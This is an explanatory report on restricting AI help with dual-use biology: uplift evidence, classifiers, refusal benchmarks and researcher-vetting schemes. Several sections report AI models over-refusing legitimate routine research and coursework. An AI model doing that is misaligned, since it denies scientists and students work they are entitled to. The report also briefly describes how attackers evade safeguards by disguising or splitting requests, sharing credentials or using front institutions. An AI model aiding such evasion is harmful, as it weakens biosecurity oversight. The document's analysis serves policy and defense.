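# Vetted access to dual-use biological capabilities in AI models, and its global fairness

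## What is being restricted, and why does it matter who asks?

Under vetted access to biological capabilities, the developer of an AI model blocks or weakens the model's help with advanced biology for the general public, but restores it for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. The case for this rests on the claims that current models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that a developer often cannot tell from a question whether the person asking it wants to make one. Experiments on the first claim have had mixed results so far, while the second is more a matter of logic.

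### Dual use

Knowledge, materials and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial research and the making of biological weapons. Live vaccines are a clear example, because anyone who makes one has to grow the pathogen it protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the further example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases, even careful researchers could not have avoided the dangerous part of the subject.

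Plenty of biology work, such as explaining a blood test or helping a student revise, carries almost no risk. Anthropic classifies virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and a good deal of drug development happens in those fields.

### Two kinds of system

General language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, take in and produce text. They mostly offer biologists protocol assistance, which is step-by-step help with laboratory work, including planning an experiment and finding out why it failed. An attacker without an experienced colleague to ask could use the same help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this help with the internet, where pages contradict one another and cannot respond when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

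Biological design models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data to predict or design biological sequences and structures. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and RFdiffusion designs new proteins to meet a specified requirement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development. Anyone else with access to such a model could make the same predictions about immune escape. These models might contribute to misuse by designing a sequence with properties that no known natural one has, though they do not teach laboratory technique.

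That prospect is still some way off. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. They also distinguish four achievements that are easily confused: designing a working protein, writing a genome-length sequence, producing a viable organism, and producing a dangerous one. The most advanced public result is 16 viable bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, built from genomes that the Evo family of DNA models generated. Their novelty is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in bacteriophages, compares the result to a language model producing something very like a famous poem after being trained on many copies of it.

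The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate. Language models working as agents can run design tools themselves, and Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed new protein binders that worked in experiments. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether general-purpose agents can recreate design models whose developers published only part of what is needed to rebuild them. If they can, restricting only one kind of system will achieve little.

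### Uplift, and how much of it there is

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available means, which in most studies means the internet. A model that repeats textbook information provides no uplift, even if the information is dangerous. Early controlled trials found little uplift. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage, and an exercise at the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

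The Virology Capabilities Test changed the tone of the discussion in 2025. It consists of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, while the leading model scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this put the model ahead of 94% of the experts. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 57%, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

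A model's own score does not measure uplift, because a person has to get help from the model and then use it. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet, using biosecurity-relevant problems from eight test sets and allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the models often did better alone than when novices used them, and all of this work was done on a computer.

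The largest trial in a physical laboratory had quite a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a non-pathogenic virus as a stand-in. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

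There were some signs that the model helped participants make progress short of completion. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

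Models that outscored virologists did little to help novices at the bench, and the usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing and struggle to write down. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had also given bad advice. In the task it examined most closely, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 29 of them went on to use the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, which would inflate that figure. Still, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and the trial's headline result comes from models that are now well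 over a year old.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They say the term conflates manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, with the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which takes years. They also say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, but very few in either group completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, which suggests that inexperience is still a substantial obstacle.

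Newer tests suggest that judgement is a weak point as well as dexterity. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step without seeing what the scientists had done. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria. The agents read past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test was small, and the company that ran it has an interest in the subject. The finding fits the concern in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

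Developers have to decide on safeguards before each release, even though this dispute is unresolved. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold, though it acknowledged that this was difficult to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

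The strongest evidence on the higher threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the exercise had only six teams and no comparison team working without the model, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

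Trials of written protocols have had more modest results. Anthropic's April card describes one in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write out a difficult but already published virology procedure. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and any one of these errors would have ruined the attempt. They did significantly better than people with only the internet, but none produced a complete protocol.

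By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5, the publicly available form of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", a firmer claim than its June assessment had made. The company later concluded that Mythos 5.1 also stayed below the higher threshold, but MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, objected that this conclusion depended on labour-intensive human exercises. OpenAI's recent evidence is no closer to real laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) excerpts a laboratory-automation test that had the model modify harmless organisms in simulation.

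There is good evidence of large uplift on written tasks, weak evidence of modest uplift in the laboratory, and reason to expect laboratory uplift to grow. Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and check the answers, while specialists mainly gain speed and breadth. This complicates the design of restrictions, because the people who could do the most good or harm with a model are trained biologists.

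### Why the wording of a request is not enough

Developers can withhold help by training the model to refuse and by watching accounts for suspicious patterns over time. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag requests or outputs in a restricted subject, do much of the daily screening. When a classifier flags something, the developer can refuse the request or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

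Anthropic builds its biology classifier by writing rules about what is and is not allowed, then training the classifier on examples that follow them. The classifier can flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones, so Anthropic sets the boundary cautiously and blocks some requests that are very probably innocent. With better rules and training data, the company can block fewer innocent requests.

However, no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell identical requests apart. Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker both ask, in the same words, why their virus culture keeps failing. A rule based only on the words must answer both or neither. If one sender in 100,000 means harm (an invented figure), blocking the question turns away 99,999 honest people to stop one attacker, and answering it helps the attacker along with everyone else. Which is worse depends on how much damage the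 attacker could do and how much good the others would have done, not on the classifier's accuracy.

Attackers make the overlap larger by choosing their words carefully. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, points out that they can also split a project into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. An honest scientist has no reason to disguise a request and may well sound more alarming than the attacker.

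Classifiers are still useful because some requests have hardly any innocent reading, and a content rule handles those well enough. The difficult requests are the dual-use ones, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

### Three ways to answer

A developer facing that middle ground can give everyone the same full answer. This policy is simple and treats a student in Kampala exactly like a professor in Boston, and anyone who accepts the laboratory trial's results could defend it. But the trial may be out of date, and a mistake could kill a great many people.

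A developer can also refuse everyone. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A more drastic option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this is hard to do without also losing knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Refusal does reduce what an attacker can get from that model, but nearly all of the burden falls on honest users.

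The remaining choice is to let the answer depend on the user, so that the vaccine researcher and the attacker can get different answers to the same question. The Forum's July 2025 taxonomy still classed identity checks and credential-based access as experimental, but by November 2026 they were part of a flagship product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on biology, while Mythos is for organizations that apply and pass verification.

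Vetted access works only when the developer controls who can use the model, so it doesn't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also replaces the difficulty of judging questions with the difficulty of verifying users. The Forum warned that reliable verification can be complex and may create barriers for legitimate users.

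## How much legitimate research do the default safeguards block?

Vetting is worthwhile only if the default safeguards hinder legitimate research. On Claude Fable 5 they clearly do, since Anthropic advises against using the public version for professional biology. For other models, whether they do depends on which requests count as legitimate, and refusal rates in published tests range from almost zero to 91%.

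### Claude Fable 5 since June 2026

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions connected with biological weapons. For Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried that well-funded attackers would seek help with risky research. Anthropic gave the example of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, without any explicit training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

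When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of how often biologists were affected. A small test published under the name seconds0 gives better evidence. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. It blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of the virology questions, so it was probably reacting to the subject more than to the danger, though the sample is too small for precise rates.

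Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution, to exempt harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new examples. In August it reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, applied the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. By that description, the change greatly helped people with basic questions, such as those about a blood test, but did very little for working virologists.

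Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, adds drug design to the list. Flagged biology requests on Fable 5 and 5.1 now go to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback. Its successor, Opus 5.5, does have one because it is enough of an improvement in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. As cheaper models improve, more of them are likely to need similar classifiers.

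### What a fallback costs the user

A fallback interrupts a researcher and removes any advantage the original model has over its replacement, which varies. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific work as agents, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, so by that measure a researcher switched to Opus 5 in August might have lost nothing. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%, even though Opus 5 handled the biology tasks that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged. In protein design, nearly half of the binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. The announcement gives no comparable figure for Opus 5, but biologists using the public version cannot access these Mythos 5.1 capabilities.

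The interruption can also be a nuisance. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so a paper in a project folder can trigger one. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original text may trigger the classifier again. For customers who connect their own software to Fable, a blocked request stops unless they have set up an automatic fallback. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It says charging for the biology requests helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reported complaints from users whose sessions had stopped mid-task.

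Safeguards are especially likely to disrupt long automated tasks, because a block at any step can spoil the whole task. A block rate that a person asking single questions would hardly notice could therefore make an agent unreliable. If each step had a hypothetical 2% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in 50 steps would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

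### The boundary and its safety margin

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. Requests past the classifier boundary go to the weaker model. Anthropic's cautious boundary falls within the harmless range, so some harmless requests go to the weaker model too. The company calls the range between this boundary and the dual-use requests a safety margin. A dual-use request that looks slightly more innocent than it is will probably still fall within the margin and go to the weaker model.

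Setting the same classifier to block less lets through more innocent requests, but also more dangerous ones. Reducing both errors requires a classifier that sorts requests better. Anthropic says its August update achieved this, and that it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But it published no miss rate alongside the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened protection.

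Youden's J is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones that it refuses. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that refuses at random scores about 0, however strict it is. *RefusalBench* (2026) applied this measure to 19 models using 141 matched prompts. Nine of the models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless ones range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, according to the project's leaderboard. Grok's J is therefore at least 0.92, and Kimi's is at most 0.09. A model can thus refuse nearly all clearly dangerous requests while refusing few harmless ones.

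### Routine work and concealed hazards

Real attackers would try to hide the danger in their requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this, using 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research, often with alarming vocabulary. In one, the user wants peptides that bind a cobra toxin, which is much like antivenom development. The other 46 are fictional requests with a concealed hazard. In one, the user wants help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is toxic. The team ran each task three times on 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs tools.

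The pairings refused between 7% and 74% of attempts at routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of attempts at tasks with concealed hazards. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model began reasoning. For instance, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined 4%.

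The safeguards would probably do better in everyday use than these results suggest. The routine tasks were full of suspicious words and the hazardous ones avoided them, so any filter that relied on wording would do badly. Some refusals of routine tasks are also intentional. Wintermute and colleagues say that developers may reasonably set different thresholds, and the cobra-toxin task falls within the toxicology and molecular design that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Some of the people behind the benchmark are also unhappy customers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

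Letting the model examine the biology may help. When the team asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, the models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, though both the gain and the sample were small. In a later test, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was the first model to score above 50% both at refusing hazards and at completing routine work, almost entirely through its own reasoning. For example, it would help to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. Its scores were only just above 50%, so it still made many errors of both kinds. LatchBio also noted that stricter models, unlike Grok 4.6, often refused harmless work in other tests, such as designing cancer vaccines.

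### Direct questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method, putting 542 expert-written questions directly to 52 models, ten times each. Of the questions, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, 149 cover dual-use research, and 144 cover harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. Refusal rates on the first two groups combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

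Over-refusal was much rarer than in the agent tests. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% and Opus 4.7 about 21%. These models' wrongful refusals were concentrated in the topics closest to harmful ones.

Much of the contrast with BioSecBench-Refusal comes from what each team counted as legitimate. In BioTIER, a model gets credit for refusing the 149 dual-use questions because it is scored as if a member of the general public were asking. Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to get answers to those questions, so a refusal that counts as a success in BioTIER can hinder a virologist's work. The 24% is therefore closer to how much the safeguards block students and doctors, while the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are closer to the work that vetted access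 would unlock.

Strict models also had gaps. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme, which BioTIER left unnamed for safety. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. Anyone Claude turned away could have used DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 questions that models were supposed to refuse. BioTIER did not check whether those answers were correct or useful.

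The team re-ran four models in July and found that the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points since May. After Google added a filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on the dangerous and dual-use questions and barely changed on the harmless ones. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by SecureBio, which built the benchmark, calls the trade-off "real but bounded". The Gemini result supports that, at least for harmless questions.

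Benchmarks can also give very different refusal rates for the same model. Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of harmless prompts in RefusalBench but no more than about 2% in BioTIER. The two teams used different prompts and may have counted refusals differently, but the gap is so wide that relying on either figure alone would be unwise.

None of this measures Fable 5 directly. Wintermute and colleagues did not test it, and the newest Claude model in BioTIER's reported results is Opus 4.8. Fable is also awkward for outsiders to test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable fell back to Opus, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with answers that Opus had written.

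### Do the blocks slow medicine and teaching?

In June, an anonymous biologist argued against the blocks in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. The biologist complained that Fable 5's safeguards stopped undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health, and warned that governments might impose similar restrictions on every new model. The biologist believes leading models could save millions of lives by speeding up biology, and objects that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its caution. The biologist instead looked through one of the company's available biology benchmarks and reported several errors, including a question about a human organ that came with mouse genes.

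The August update addressed much of the complaint about coursework and health. The claim about medicine is harder to assess, partly because the same post argues that slow experiments hold biology back more than a lack of thinking does. If so, losing access to a cleverer model should delay new treatments less than the author fears. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold. Both claims could be right, because faster design doesn't shorten clinical trials.

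None of these benchmarks followed a working laboratory, so they can't settle how much legitimate research the safeguards block. A scientist who meets a refusal might reword the question and lose a minute, accept the weaker model's answer, try another company's model, or drop the analysis. These outcomes disrupt research to very different degrees, but they all count the same in a refusal rate. Marshall and colleagues list the real-world harm of over-refusal among the questions they still have to study. To measure it, someone would need to log refusals in real laboratories and find out what the researchers did next. There is even less evidence on teaching, little more than user complaints and the school questions blocked at launch.

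Anthropic's reply to its critics is that waiting for a more precise classifier, which would have blocked less, would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fairly convincing defence of the launch, because people outside biology got the model earlier and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay.

Anthropic blocks professional virology and drug design because the work is dual-use, and it no longer presents the block as a temporary lack of precision. Better classifiers alone will not lift these restrictions, so the promise of greater precision is a poor defence of them. Anthropic offers the affected researchers its Life Sciences Verification Program, which can help only if the company can recognise them.

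## How can a developer tell that an applicant is a legitimate researcher?

A developer checking an applicant has four separate questions to answer: who the person is, which organisation they belong to, what they want the model for, and whether their workplace does biological work safely. A good answer to one is only weak evidence about the others. A university virologist with a genuine passport and a well-run laboratory could still intend harm. An honest scientist between jobs would fail the check on organisation and probably the one on workplace safety.

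The main proposals for combining these checks in AI have not yet been put into practice. Most practical experience comes from companies that sell synthetic DNA and from the US system for controlling dangerous pathogens.

### What each check can establish

Identity is the cheapest thing to check. An applicant shows a government document or takes a video call, and commercial services can do this for under $2 a person, according to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025). The developer can then check the applicant's name against sanctions lists, ban the person after misuse or give the name to the police. However, a name is not evidence of good intentions, and someone else may be using the account if an approved user has shared the login. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing and spoofing among the problems that developers still have to solve before they can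 give verified scientists wider access. Identity checks may also put off honest people. One interviewee in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) was concerned that scientists may fear funding cuts or intimidation if their research interests become known.

Applicants can show their affiliation with a work email address, a staff page, publications or an ORCID record, which is linked to a permanent identifier for each researcher. An email address shows only that an institution once gave the person an account. Publications are stronger evidence, but they take years to accumulate, so relying on them favours senior scientists. All of these checks can miss a front institution that a hostile government has set up with a convincing website, or a malicious insider whose affiliation is real.

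Purpose is the hardest to establish. Applicants can describe a project, supply a grant award or name a colleague who will confirm the work. A grant is better evidence than a description written for the application, because a funder has already examined the project. But a real project can provide cover for a second one, and intentions can change after approval. Developers can also ask for a signed commitment. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for protecting hazardous biological data, describes secure computing environments where researchers and their institutions sign agreements that limit them to public-interest projects. A signed agreement gives the host clear grounds for removing anyone who breaks it, though it doesn't reveal what the signer intends.

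To check that an applicant's workplace is safe, a developer can ask about a biosafety committee, a named biosafety officer or a government licence. For example, the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* explains that anyone in Great Britain who wants to keep certain animal pathogens needs a licence from the Health and Safety Executive. This evidence is most useful against accidents and unsupervised work, and less useful against a deliberate attacker, who can take a model's answer to another laboratory. It also doesn't suit computational biologists, many of whom have no laboratory.

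### The NTI framework: stricter checks for riskier tools

Managed access is the policy of letting only validated users use a risky tool, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Carter and Butchello wrote their version for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, which published it in January 2026. They drew on six case studies of organisations that share biological data or models, interviews with 15 more people, and a workshop.

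The framework covers biological design models and similar tools. The check on a user depends on how risky the tool is and how much of it the user receives. Some users get the full model, meaning its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Others send requests through an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on a computer that the developer or another host controls.

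| Risk level of the tool | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A broad protein or genome model with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
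| 4 (high) | Learns from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a credible interest in biological AI. An institutional email address is one way to show that link. Carter and Butchello compare the process to registering with GISAID, a database of influenza and other pathogen sequences.

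A user who needs a reason for access faces a closer identity check, by phone, video or government document. The user must also show some connection with science, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer that does relevant work. The framework adds a training module on preventing misuse, if one is available. Where access requires a specific project, the developer also looks at funding documents and institutional support, and may contact someone else at the institution who knows about the plans.

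API access lowers the requirement by one step because the host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. As a result, even users of a level 4 tool don't have to document a specific project if they access it through an API. This approach relies heavily on monitoring, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

The developer also has to assign the risk level correctly, and no established method exists for this. Carter and Butchello suggest starting with a list of ways each type of tool could help someone make a weapon. A tool's level may then rise if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. The level 3 example closely resembles the adeno-associated virus work that Anthropic cited when it restricted Fable 5. Under the NTI framework, a narrow model for that virus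 could be available through an API after little more than a check of email and affiliation. A general model with similar capabilities across many viruses would probably rate higher.

Vetting also costs money. Smaller organisations in the case studies cited hosting bills, legal fees and staff time, while the US national laboratories already had the lawyers and procedures they needed. One foundation did without formal vetting because it mostly shared data with people it already knew, which would not work for a public product. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a 2026 blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees reward openly released software and mostly give no credit for a managed release. It predicts that this will limit adoption in the academic laboratories that develop many of the models.

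### "Know Your Scientist": institutions vouch for their staff

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions do most of the vetting. Their scheme borrows from banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a client is before the bank starts watching for suspicious transactions. They argue that software can't yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so developers need to know whether they can trust the person designing it.

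In the first of the scheme's three tiers, researchers apply through their employer. The employer confirms the applicant's identity, role and intended use, and the developer accepts the endorsement if it trusts the institution. Developers could base that trust on whether the institution has a biosafety committee, does government-funded research that already carries oversight rules, or has a good compliance record. They could set stricter requirements for a model that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model. The scheme excludes anyone on US sanctions, terrorism or export-control lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

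In the second tier, software compares each design the model produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a match can lead to a human review. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has declared a project on influenza vaccines and generates sequences resembling viral proteins. The reviewer would confirm that the sequences fit the project and let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would trigger a more serious review.

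A developer that cannot verify an applicant's statement of purpose at the start can still compare it with how the applicant later uses the model. This works best when the stated purpose is narrow, because an attacker who claims to be developing influenza vaccines could explain many suspicious outputs.

The third tier monitors each user's behaviour over time for repeated flags, unusual access patterns or drift from the declared research. These signals add up, so a user can reach the threshold for review without any single alarming event. A human reviewer then decides whether to suspend the user.

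Users who misuse a model lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such users can lose access for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues expect this to make institutions careful. It may also make them overcautious, since a university that endorses an unusual applicant bears the risk while the applicant gets most of the benefit. The proposal leaves review times and appeals to each developer, so a rejected researcher has no guaranteed way to challenge the decision.

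Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could create front institutions, and that an insider could test the system's limits slowly enough to avoid notice. They expect little inconvenience for honest users, because researchers already need institutional approval for grants and laboratory work. This expectation is plausible for researchers at a large university, but Feldman and colleagues have not tested it.

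### Wybitul's framework: a different check for each kind of answer

Under Wybitul's proposal, the proof a user must provide depends on what the model is about to reveal. The developer works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set the proof required for each. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, users need no proof for basic knowledge, proof of identity for protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate for information about viral surface proteins.

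When the model starts to produce restricted material, the system looks up the user's permissions. If the user lacks the required permission, the system may refuse and show which check they would need to pass to get the answer. If it is less clear that the material is restricted, the system can allow the answer but log it for closer review.

A developer could recognise restricted material with classifiers like those already in use. It could also train separate models for different groups of users, though maintaining dozens of them would be impractical. Wybitul suggests confining each restricted subject to its own module within a single model. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody has shown that this method works for sorting biological risks.

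Wybitul makes a strong case for offering verification wherever a developer already refuses requests. Users who verify themselves can get an answer, and those who prefer not to are no worse off. This need not reduce safety if the check deters nearly all attackers.

Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely is harder to defend, since it inconveniences people who have had no trouble so far. The argument for it is that it would hinder attackers who split a harmful request into parts. Wybitul estimates that checking every user who asked about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from a keyword search of the topics in a million conversations with Claude.

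Like Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5, this average understates the effect on biologists. A microbiologist with the right certificate would only need to verify once, but one without it could face refusals all day. Wybitul recognises that some countries may not issue suitable certificates, and proposes approving their researchers manually in the meantime. Wybitul also warns that linking real names to questions risks surveillance and leaks.

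### How DNA companies screen customers

Companies that make DNA to order already have to decide whether to trust a customer with hazardous material. The US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2023) advises that people without a legitimate and peaceful purpose should not be able to get genetic material that could contribute to harm, even if it doesn't come from an officially listed pathogen.

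According to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, DNA synthesis companies are advised to verify every customer's identity and check government lists of blocked people and organisations. They are also advised to look for red flags such as an unclear need for the DNA, delivery to a private address, odd payment methods and unusual requests for confidentiality.

If an order contains a "sequence of concern", such as one from a listed pathogen, the seller should check further that the customer is legitimate. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions the intended use, the customer's affiliation and the name of a biosafety officer as useful evidence. Customers who pass the material to colleagues should consider whether those colleagues also have a legitimate use for it. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University recommends that companies selling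 benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, verify both the buyer and the institution. The institution should also agree to help restrict access to the machine.

For these high-risk orders, DNA companies often ask for more than level 4 of the NTI framework would require, including a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are reasonable for AI because software doesn't supply physical material. They add that tools connected to laboratory robots may need further oversight.

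DNA companies also have an easier decision because they can examine a specific sequence before sending it to a known address, whereas an AI developer usually approves a person before knowing what they will ask. Even so, a customer rejected by one DNA company can try another that checks less carefully. Chan and colleagues found in September 2026 that no binding verification regime covered either DNA synthesis or access to AI models.

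### SecureDNA's exemption certificates

SecureDNA, which a foundation launched in late 2022, is a screening system that lets DNA makers compare orders with a secret database of hazards. Some researchers have good reason to order a listed hazard, so the system lets a biosafety officer give them an exemption token. This digital file identifies the researcher and lets them order certain dangerous sequences between set dates.

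The token carries a digital signature, which the DNA maker can trace through a chain of certificates back to the SecureDNA Foundation. This lets someone close to the laboratory make the judgement and a distant company check it automatically. The token covers particular hazards instead of all of biology, and it expires. AI developers could copy both features.

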